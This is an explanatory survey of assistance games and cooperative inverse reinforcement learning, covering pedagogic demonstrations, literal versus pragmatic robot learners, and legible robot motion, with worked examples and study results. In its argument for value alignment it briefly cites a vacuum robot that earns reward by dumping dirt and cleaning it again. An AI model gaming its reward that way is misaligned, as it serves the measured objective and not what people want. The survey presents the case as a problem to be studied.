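So expert demonstration is not always the best response to a learner that expects it. The robot's best responses stay the same when the human starts teaching, because one of each still implies an average θ of 0.5. The new pair of policies is therefore stable, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify it as the best pair.

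The gain is small here, though. Averaged over every θ, the pair earns 69 points with expert demonstration and about 69.3 with teaching, because the two kinds of human behave differently only when θ is in the narrow range around 0.5. The theorem shows that teaching can be better, but the size of the advantage depends on the task.

### Instructive demonstrations

To see whether teaching helps in a larger task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learns to move around a grid. The human steers the robot during the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random cell and acts alone. Each cell's features measure how close it is to certain known points, and θ is now the list of feature weights. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the noisy-rational rule to whole paths.

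Finding the human's exact best response would take too long, so the simulated human uses an approximation. It calculates φ(θ), the average feature counts that the robot would expect from a noisy demonstrator with the true weights. It then picks the path τ that maximises

θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

The first part is the path's reward, and the second penalizes feature counts that would mislead the robot. The constant η sets the balance between them.

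Suppose there are two good areas with weights of 1 and 0.8, and the robot expects average counts of 6 and 4. An expert who stays in the better area has counts of 10 and 0, which earn 10 points but are at a squared distance of 32 from the counts the robot expects. An instructive path with counts of 6 and 4 earns only 9.2 points but matches the expected counts exactly. With η = 0.1, the expert's path scores 6.8 and the instructive path scores 9.2.

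In the paper's illustration, the expert likewise went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. The instructive path visited both good areas, and the reward the robot inferred was much closer to the true one.

The experiment used 500 randomly drawn rewards and either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret than expert ones with both numbers of features. They also brought the inferred reward, and the path it would produce, closer to the true ones, and these two advantages were larger with 3 features. The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would learn, so the results show what a well-informed teacher could achieve. Ho and colleagues' experiments provide the evidence that people also change their behaviour when they are demonstrating a task.

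Regret also depended on the rationality parameter β that the robot assumed, and was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that assumes a β near zero learns nothing from any path, and one that assumes a very high β cannot distinguish the many rewards that share a best path. At intermediate values, the robot expects some visits to second-best areas, so the demonstrator can use those visits to show how good the areas are.

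### The argument for building machines this way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose CIRL as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making a machine's actions serve what people value. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People often misstate what they want, and a machine that pursues a misstated objective can do harm. A vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.
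2. A machine should therefore aim to maximise the human's actual reward while being uncertain what that reward is.
3. The human knows the reward and acts on it, so human behaviour is evidence about it.
4. The human and the machine can arrive at policies that fit together, so that the machine interprets the human's actions correctly.
5. The machine will then learn the reward as it goes along, and will serve the human better than a machine with a fixed and possibly mistaken objective.

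This argument also assumes that the robot shares its reward with a single human. If a robot serves several people and maximises the sum of their rewards, each of them may gain by exaggerating a preference. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how far people are discouraged from exaggerating when doing so means acting against their own preferences. Even with one person, the argument depends heavily on that person knowing the reward and on the person and the robot managing to coordinate.

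### When people are still learning what they want

An AI Alignment Forum post, *learning known information when the information is not*, objects that nobody has a complete reward function to convey. People have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences within each, and a single reward exists only once some process combines them. If different processes would give different results, the human in a CIRL game has no definite θ to observe at the start.

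In a milder case, the reward may exist but the person is still learning what it is, like someone trying different ways to arrange a desk. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this with a row of slot machines, or arms, whose chances of paying out are unknown. In each round the human asks for an arm, and the robot, which sees only these requests, pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees whether it paid out.

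If the human knew which arm was best and requested it most often, the robot could pull the most requested arm and make only a limited number of mistakes. When the human is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. An unlucky start may lead the human to request the worse arm. The robot then keeps pulling it, and neither of them finds out that the other arm is better.

Chan and colleagues simulated five learning strategies with four arms and 50 rounds, where each successful pull earned one point. They trained one robot for each strategy and another that assumed the human already knew the best arm and occasionally slipped. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance:

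| How the human learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the human knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the arm with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an arm that paid and leaves one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each arm as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

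Four of the five learners did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew the reward than with no help. The easiest learner to help repeated an arm after a reward and switched after a loss. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, because it abandons even the best arm after a single loss. But each request reveals whether the last pull gave a reward, so the robot can track the results and choose the arms itself. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can do as well as the best possible player who sees every reward. A robot can therefore help a person who is still learning, provided it has an accurate model of how they learn. The learners' strategies were simple algorithms, and it is unknown how real people would compare.

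People may also know what they value without being able to rank every pair of options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person with two conflicting values who has to choose anyway. Suppose one flat is 2 points better for comfort and another is 2 points better for location. A person whose weighting of the two varies slightly around one half will pick each flat about half the time. A robot that looks for a single reward would conclude that the person is nearly indifferent or often makes mistakes, although both differences matter to them.

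In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human. Deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of the human's reward and regards the human as error-prone. Forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare makes them look error-prone, which can affect whether the robot accepts supervision. Their paper therefore proposes letting people answer that the options are incomparable.

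### Agreeing on what an action means

Even when the human knows the reward, the human and the robot have to interpret the same action in the same way. In the paperclip game, they could use a reversed code in which making two paperclips means that the human prefers staples. If θ is 0.2, they earn 0.4 points from the human's two paperclips and 72 from the robot's 90 staples, or 72.4 in total. With the ordinary code, they earn 73.6. Neither player would gain by switching codes alone, so the reversed code is stable too. But if the human uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and they earn only 19.6.

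Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They wrote that the best pair of policies represents what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, and that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice. Nobody can program the human to follow the chosen policy. The researchers left for future work the question of how two independent players reach compatible policies.

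The solutions can include signals that a person might never think of. In one of Malik and colleagues' cooking games, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat. In the best pair of policies, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human does not want soup. Across games with different numbers of recipes, such solutions always produced the right meal, while pairs in which the robot used ordinary IRL and the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

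Malik and colleagues also paired robots trained for CIRL with simulated humans who did not teach. With four recipes, the pair made the right meal more than 90 percent of the time when the human taught. When the human acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70 percent for a rational human and 40 percent for a noisy one. A robot that expects teaching can therefore do badly with people who don't teach, a risk that later studies examined with human participants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) argues that when a robot's model of the human is wrong, following orders can be better than acting on its inferences.

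Some games may give both sides a natural starting point. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building alone would have to place the next block at the side for the wide shape, but could use either position for the tall one and might choose each half the time.

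If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is b, a block at the side therefore raises it to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 20 percent, the probability rises to only 33 percent, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the human will get the wide shape built, however rational the robot assumes the human to be.

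The ambiguity disappears when each player reasons about the other. A human who wants the tall shape should place the block on top, since only that shape has a block there. A robot that expects this can infer that a human who places the block at the side wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The players need no prior agreement because both start from how a person would act alone.

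The paperclip game does not meet these conditions, because the human with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 points by signalling. The proof also requires nearly perfect rationality and a human who reasons about the robot exactly as the robot expects. The paper tests the method by calculation, without human participants.

Players could also learn to coordinate through repetition. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the human and the robot separate learning algorithms for a game in which θ can change every round. The algorithms guarantee the pair an average reward of at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero over many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, a randomised counterpart of P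 = NP.

Learning is much faster when the human and robot agree in advance on a code that lets the human announce a change of policy through a series of actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it. Unlike the robot in Chan and colleagues' study, this one sees the reward after every round. The human has to follow an algorithm that plans for both players and rarely changes its policy, so the guarantee does not cover people who behave in their own way.

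The alternative is to study how people behave and train the robot to respond to that. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which could be for any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, then searches ahead for the most useful action to take.

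The choice of human model mattered a great deal. A model trained to maximise reward with some randomness, much like the noisy-rational rule, finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent, and it predicted their individual actions poorly. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players finished 26 percent and predicted people's actions far better, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

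Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with one trained only by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the main assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. This approach needs no agreed code because it treats human behaviour as fixed during training, so the results do not show whether a person and an assistant would develop better signals together over time.

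## Learners who know they are being taught

A pragmatic learner, unlike the literal learner described earlier, assumes the teacher chose the demonstration in order to teach, so it can also learn from what the teacher chose not to show. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the difference with a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass.

The robot already knows it may use the pavement, which is as quick as crossing the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone who only wants to reach the goal crosses the grass half the time, while a teacher always crosses it to show that this is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

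Suppose the robot initially considers both rules equally likely and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner reasons that this was certain if the grass is off limits and had a probability of one half if it is open, so its belief in "off limits" rises to 67 percent. A pragmatic learner becomes certain, because a teacher would have crossed open grass. Both use Bayes' rule and differ only in the probability they give to the demonstration d:

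Literal: P(R | d) ∝ P(d | R, doing the task) × P(R)

Pragmatic: P(R | d) ∝ P(d | R, teaching) × P(R)

### Asking what a good teacher would have shown

Brown and Niekum illustrate this kind of reasoning with a Markov chain, a row of orange, white and black cells in which the agent can move left or right. A simplified version has four cells, which from left to right are orange, white, white and black. The task ends when the agent reaches the orange or black cell, and each white cell gives a small negative reward. The learner sees one demonstration, which starts in the white cell next to the black one and moves right.

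This demonstration fits two policies. If the two colours are worth about the same, the agent should go to the nearer one from each white cell. If black is worth clearly more, it should go right from both. A literal learner has no reason to prefer either policy. But a teacher who wanted to show that black is worth more would have started next to orange and walked away from it. A pragmatic learner therefore infers that the colours are worth about the same, although no demonstration went near the orange cell.

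Brown and Niekum's Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) multiplies the usual likelihood by a score for how informative the whole set of demonstrations D would be if R were the true reward:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R)

The product covers every demonstrated state and action. The constant λ sets how strongly the learner believes that it has a good teacher, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL. The learner calculates the gap in four steps:

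1. It finds the optimal policy for R and the constraints that define that policy's behavioural equivalence class.
2. It runs Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) to find good demonstrations of R, and keeps as many as it has actually seen.
3. It scores both sets of demonstrations by how closely the constraints they establish match the full list.
4. It takes the absolute difference between the two scores.

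In the four-cell row, each policy has two constraints. If the colours are worth about the same, no single demonstration can establish both, so the one shown scores 0.5, as high as any other, and the gap between it and the best is 0. If black is worth clearly more, a demonstration starting next to orange would score 1, so the gap is 0.5. With λ = 1, a learner that began with even odds would end up 62 percent sure that the colours are worth about the same. With λ = 10, it would be 99.3 percent sure.

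Brown and Niekum compared BIO-IRL with ordinary Bayesian IRL on a simulated task of moving balls from 36 positions on a table into four corner bins. They drew 50 random rewards for the bins and the table, and gave both learners SCOT's demonstrations one at a time. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations to learn a good policy. But BIO-IRL also uses SCOT to work out what a good teacher would show, so its model of the teacher was exactly right. The experiment does not show how well it would learn from a human teacher.

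### When each side allows for the other

A teacher who knows that the learner is pragmatic may change the lesson, and the learner may then have to change its interpretation. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of strategies at which this process settles. They work with CIRL games, in which only the human knows the shared reward. Leaving out the robot's own action, which the human sees before choosing, their solution has two parts:

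P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) × b(θ)

The first line is the noisy-rational rule, with a value Q that also depends on the robot's belief b. The second is the robot's update to a new belief b′. The two lines depend on each other because an action is worth more to the human if it leads the robot to a belief that makes the robot more helpful. Fisac and colleagues solve them together, working backwards from the end of the game.

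In one example, a human and a robot cook either soup or salad. The human wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers that the human wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to work out the recipe.

Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes:

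| Human's rationality β | Human acts as if alone, literal robot | Human teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little at β = 1 because the human often sends the wrong signal. The comparison changes the human and the robot together, so it cannot show which change caused the improvement.

Malik and colleagues used their faster exact method, which avoids searching through the human's possible rules, to solve larger games of this kind. With two ingredients and four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

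The success rates given earlier for their game with four recipes were averages over four kinds of robot. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal:

| Human | Robot expects teaching without errors | Robot expects teaching with errors | Robot expects no teaching and no errors | Robot expects no teaching, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
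| Teaches, with errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, with errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour affected the results far more than the robot's assumptions about the human did. When the human taught, a literal robot that assumed the human chose perfectly did as well as the pragmatic robots. When the human was error-prone and didn't teach, the literal robot that allowed for errors did best, but it still failed more than half the time.

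### A small study with people

Malik and colleagues then ran what they called a very preliminary study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, once for each number of possible recipes from two to five. Participants had only two turns, so they could not finish without the robot's help. The researchers told them that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, and that the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

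Across all the games, people succeeded slightly more often with the student, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They did significantly better with the student when there were five recipes, and about equally well with both robots when there were fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred the student, and nine found it easier to work with.

The result for five recipes rests on 12 attempts with each robot, and the labels may have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most of them taught both robots, the observer had the wrong model of its partner, and the study does not show how well the student would do with people who don't teach.

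### Learners that practise on their own behaviour

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses "pragmatic" for a different kind of learner. In its experiments, simulated robot arms arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the blue one is further away. Moving blue next to red might mean the goal is to put those two together or to gather all three. A pedagogic teacher who wants only red and blue together moves red to blue instead, away from green.

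During training, the pedagogic teacher gets an extra reward whenever it correctly infers its own goal from its own movements. This cut the share of ambiguous demonstrations in a set of difficult cases from 64 to 9 percent. The pragmatic learner gets the same kind of reward for its own movements. It interprets a demonstration by finding the goal under which it would have acted that way itself, without a model of the teacher's intentions. The more its own behaviour differs between goals, the better it can tell which goal a demonstration shows.

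The researchers tested all four combinations:

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 | Goals inferred, 1,000 | Goals reached, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

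With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. The pragmatic learner also did well with an ordinary teacher, because it never assumes the teacher is choosing demonstrations to be informative. However, it depended on the teacher telling it whether each guess was right, and it kept only the demonstrations it had interpreted correctly.

### When the learner expects teaching and doesn't get it

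A pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is teaching it, may draw conclusions that are too strong. If someone takes the pavement without thinking about the robot, the robot will wrongly become certain that the grass is off limits. A literal robot, which doesn't assume it is being taught, learns too little from a person who is teaching. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse.

Suppose the robot now has to make a trip of its own on which avoiding the grass means a long detour. Compared with a robot that knows the rule, it loses 6 points if it makes the detour unnecessarily or crosses grass that is off limits. It can also ask first, which costs 1 point. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot asks, because a detour has a one-in-three chance of being unnecessary and so would lose 2 points on average. The pragmatic robot is certain and makes the detour. The average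 losses are:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 0.5 | 0 |
| Just does the task | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any game where the human and robot share the payoff U:

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal) ≥ U(non-teacher, pragmatic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. First, the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. Second, a teacher by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher would. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a non-teacher. The teacher does not have to teach perfectly, so the result allows for many kinds of human error.

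Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be the safer choice. But their central comparison, between a literal robot with a teacher and a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher, changes both the robot and the person, and a designer can choose only the robot. In the example, making the robot pragmatic gains 0.5 points with a teacher and loses 0.75 with a non-teacher, so it is better on average if more than 60 percent of people teach. If asking lost 1.9 points instead of 1, the pragmatic robot would gain 0.95 with a teacher and lose only 0.075 with a non-teacher, so it would be better on average if more than about 7 percent of people taught. The four pairings of robot and person rank in the same order in both cases, so choosing which robot to build requires knowing how many people teach and how bad each mistake is, which the proof does not cover.

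The experimental evidence is a stronger argument for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations Ho and colleagues had collected from people crossing a grid of safe and dangerous colours. Each robot had to guess which of eight possible rewards was the true one. The pragmatic robot was least accurate with people who were only doing the task. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were showing, although the difference was not statistically significant. When simulated people followed the model of teaching exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

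Real people therefore differed from the model in some way that hurt the pragmatic robot more than the literal one. One reason may be that some of the people asked to teach did not. The teaching model fit only 70 percent of the showing group better than the doing model did, while the doing model was the better fit for 90 percent of the doing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 percent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

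Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model, in which people mix teaching with doing the task, did not help either. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Their proof uses a small dataset that could describe nine cooks, three of whom want soup and six salad. Two of the soup cooks fetch a pot, four of the salad cooks chop spinach, and the other three cooks chop tomatoes, which could mean either meal. An accurate model and an inaccurate one both correctly predict that a third of soup cooks will start with tomatoes. For salad cooks, the accurate model predicts one third and the inaccurate model two thirds.

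The accurate model gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that the inaccurate model does. But if the robot starts with even odds, it learns nothing from seeing a cook chop tomatoes when it uses the accurate model, while the inaccurate model makes it 67 percent sure the cook wants salad. Two of the three cooks who chopped tomatoes did want salad, so the inaccurate model gives the true goals a higher probability, 15 percent compared with 12.5. Its error happens to offset the robot's prior, which was wrong for a group where most people wanted salad.

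These results are compatible with those of Malik and colleagues, because the conditions were very different. Malik and colleagues' participants knew which robot expected teaching, saw how it responded, and had only two turns to send a signal. Ho and colleagues' participants demonstrated to an imagined person, over long paths that allowed many ways of teaching. A pragmatic robot is more likely to help when people know what it expects and have a simple way to provide it. Neither study tested this by varying what people knew while keeping the task the same.

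### A reply based on control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot has an advantage even if its model of people is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. In their block-building game, a literal robot always builds the tall shape if it initially gives the wide one a probability below one third. With a pragmatic robot, the human can choose the shape by placing a block at the side for wide or on top for tall.

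This gives more control to people who know the code, but others may get the wrong shape. Suppose 20 percent of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who use the code. But people who want the tall shape and don't use the code place their block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide shape. It is right with 60 percent of people who don't use the code, so the pragmatic robot does better overall than the literal one only if more than half of people use the code.

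### Language models as learners and teachers

Recent experiments with language models address only parts of this question. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Skepticism* that older models such as GPT-4o respond differently to a deliberate correction of a translation than to an answer revealed by accident, but their task does not involve inferring a reward.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as teachers. Each model saw a learner's path through a network with rewards along the way, and could reveal one connection to help the learner find a better path. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher that works out which connections the learner doesn't know about. Prompting the models to think about the learner's knowledge or the rewards did not reliably improve their later teaching,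 and sometimes made it worse.

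## Legible motion and predictable motion

Someone learning from a demonstration can wait until the end before drawing a conclusion, but someone working beside a robot often can't. If the robot reaches towards two objects, the person needs to know which one it will take while its hand is still moving.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legible motion and predictable motion are different and often conflict. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot would make its goal clear if it moved as people expected.

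The two definitions correspond to the two inferences that Csibra and Gergely distinguished. Legibility concerns inferring the goal from the motion, and predictability concerns inferring the motion from the goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to a difference in handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read the result, but use their usual scrawl in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect that scrawl, even though careful writing would be easier to read.

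Predictable motion is more than consistent motion. Dragan (2015) calls motion consistent if similar tasks produce similar paths. A robot can move consistently and still surprise people every time if its planning program ignores what they expect.

### Scoring a path

Both properties depend on a cost C, which measures how inefficient a path seems to the observer. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and the simplest example is the length of the path. The observer expects the robot to keep the cost low but allows for some deviation, so the probability of a path ξ to a goal G falls exponentially with its cost:

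P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

This is the noisy-rational rule for whole paths. The rationality parameter β does not appear because Dragan and Srinivasa include it in the cost. The predictability score is simply

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

and the most predictable path is the cheapest one.

Legibility is harder to calculate because the observer has seen only the beginning of the path, from the start S to the current point Q. The derivation has four steps:

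1. Bayes' rule makes the probability of a goal proportional to P(S→Q | G) × P(G), where P(G) is the observer's prior.
2. P(S→Q | G) is the share of all possible paths from S to G that begin with the motion seen so far, with each path weighted by its probability.
3. Adding up all possible paths is impractical, so the cheapest path stands in for the rest. If V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, all the ways of finishing from Q together contribute about exp(−V_G(Q)), times a constant. All the paths from the start contribute about exp(−V_G(S)), times a constant.
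4. Putting these together gives the observer's belief in each goal:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp( −( C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S) ) ) × P(G)

The expression in the inner brackets is the size of the detour, which is the cost so far plus the lowest cost of finishing, minus the cost of going straight to the goal from the start. The larger the detour would be for a particular goal, the less the observer believes in that goal. The constants drop out if the cost is quadratic, as it is in Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, which use squared speed added up along the path. For path length, the formula is a rougher approximation.

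The legibility score is a weighted average of the observer's belief in the true goal G\* over the whole motion:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. A common choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so the weight falls steadily to zero. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a path scores well if the observer becomes confident in the right goal early.

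### Two objects and two paths

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one object on the right at (1, 4) and another on the left at (−1, 4), each 4.12 units away. The robot wants the object on the right. The cost function is path length, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely to be the target.

It could go straight there, passing through (0.25, 1). Or it could move diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up, which makes the path 4.41 units long, or 7 percent longer. The observer would calculate the following detours:

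| Position of the hand | Detour if the goal is on the right | Detour if the goal is on the left | Belief in the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the straight path | 0 | 0.16 | 54% |
| (1, 1), on the bent path | 0.29 | 0.90 | 65% |

The straight path is perfectly efficient for reaching the object on the right, but at this point it is almost as efficient for reaching the one on the left. The bent path is slightly inefficient for the right object and much more inefficient for the left one, and the observer learns from this difference.

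To calculate the legibility scores, suppose the hand rises at the same steady rate on both paths and the observer's belief counts at five moments:

| Height of the hand | Weight | Belief on the straight path | Belief on the bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 54% | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 61% | 70% |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The bent path has a legibility score of 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the straight one. But its predictability score is about a quarter lower, at 0.012 compared with 0.016.

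The belief reaches only 88 percent when the hand arrives, because this observer still allows that the hand may move on to the other object. An observer who expected more efficient motion would be more confident throughout. Tripling β, for example, would raise the beliefs at a height of 1 to 62 percent on the straight path and 86 percent on the bent one.

Dragan explains that legibility and predictability can conflict because the observer's probabilities add up to one across goals, while the robot searches across paths. A path can therefore be very likely for a given goal and still be poor evidence for it, if it is also likely for another goal. Ho and colleagues' pedagogic teacher also chooses a path based on the belief it will give a literal observer. The legibility score differs because it counts that belief at every moment and gives the earliest moments the most weight.

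Dragan and Srinivasa's program generates the bend automatically by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. These adjustments exaggerate the motion, as animators have long done to make movements readable, but the score does not limit how far the exaggeration can go.

### Why the route so far drops out

The cost so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. At (1, 1), only the remaining distances matter: 3 to the right object and 3.61 to the left one. The starting point still matters if the objects are at different distances from it. If the left object were half as far from the start, an observer who omitted V_G(S) would give it a probability of 89 percent before the hand moved.

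This observer's belief therefore depends on where the hand is, not on how it got there. Suppose the hand first swung left to (−1, 1) and then crossed to (1, 1). The observer's belief in the right object would fall to 35 percent and then rise to 65 percent, the same value it would have reached if the hand had gone directly to (1, 1). The detour would still lower the legibility score, because the score includes the time when the observer favoured the wrong object.

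In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) prove a similar result for programs that infer where someone is going. Their example is a passenger who criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a paper and get coffee on the way to a gate. A program given only the passenger's entry point and current location can rank the gates in the same order as one that has tracked every step. This saves a lot of computation, and the program can work out the rankings before the passenger arrives.

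The cancellation works only if the observer applies the same cost to the path so far whatever the goal is. Dragan's thesis gives a more general formula in which each goal has its own cost. For example, if people expected a robot to move more slowly towards a full glass than towards a tin, a slow start would be evidence that it was going for the glass. The observer would then have to remember how the robot's hand had moved.

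### A test with 432 people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties also conflict for real observers. The participants watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a human. Each character had a direct path, which scored higher on predictability under the formulas, and a path that bent to the right, which scored higher on legibility.

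The researchers tried to remove other clues. They cropped the human's head out of the videos to hide where the person was looking, and they kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same on both paths.

Some participants rated predictability. They knew which object the character would take, and drew the path they expected. They then watched both videos and rated how well each matched their expectation on a 7-point scale. The others watched one video without knowing the goal, and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew which object the character would take. They scored zero if they were wrong, and if they were right, they scored more for answering earlier.

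People who watched the legible paths scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths. Guessing at random times would have scored 2.5. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained only about 2 percent of the variation in each measure. HERB's two paths also had similar theoretical legibility scores, 0.67 and 0.63, so the experiment did not test strongly exaggerated motion.

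The legibility advantage appeared weaker for the human than for the dot and HERB, although the difference between characters was not significant. People who watched the human's bent reach usually identified the right object, but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that observers have firm expectations about how people move, so even a slightly odd reach makes observers less confident.

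The predictability ratings varied more. For the dot, the direct path clearly matched expectations better than the bent one. The researchers report the same for the human, but with a p-value of 0.28, so the difference is not significant unless that figure is a misprint. For HERB, the bent path matched expectations at least as well as the direct one. When people drew the path they expected from HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew something like the legible path.

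### Five people, five expectations

To understand the result for HERB, the researchers asked five people with no technical background how they thought it would reach for the object. Each described a different motion or gave a different reason for it:

- One thought that HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- One also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
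- One thought HERB was too stiff to reach directly and would move one joint at a time, along two straight lines.
- One expected it to grasp the object from above, which would suit the shape of its hand.
- One thought it would push against the other object to help it get a grip.

The predictability formula therefore used the wrong cost function for these people. A straight path is the most predictable only if the observer expects the robot to take the shortest route. A robot would need a different cost function for each of the five people to be predictable to all of them.

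The two people who expected HERB to come from the right were thinking about avoiding a collision. Avoiding a collision can bend the path in the same way as making it legible. But the two aims lead to different paths when the obstacle is not a possible goal. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path went closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because this made the goal clearer.

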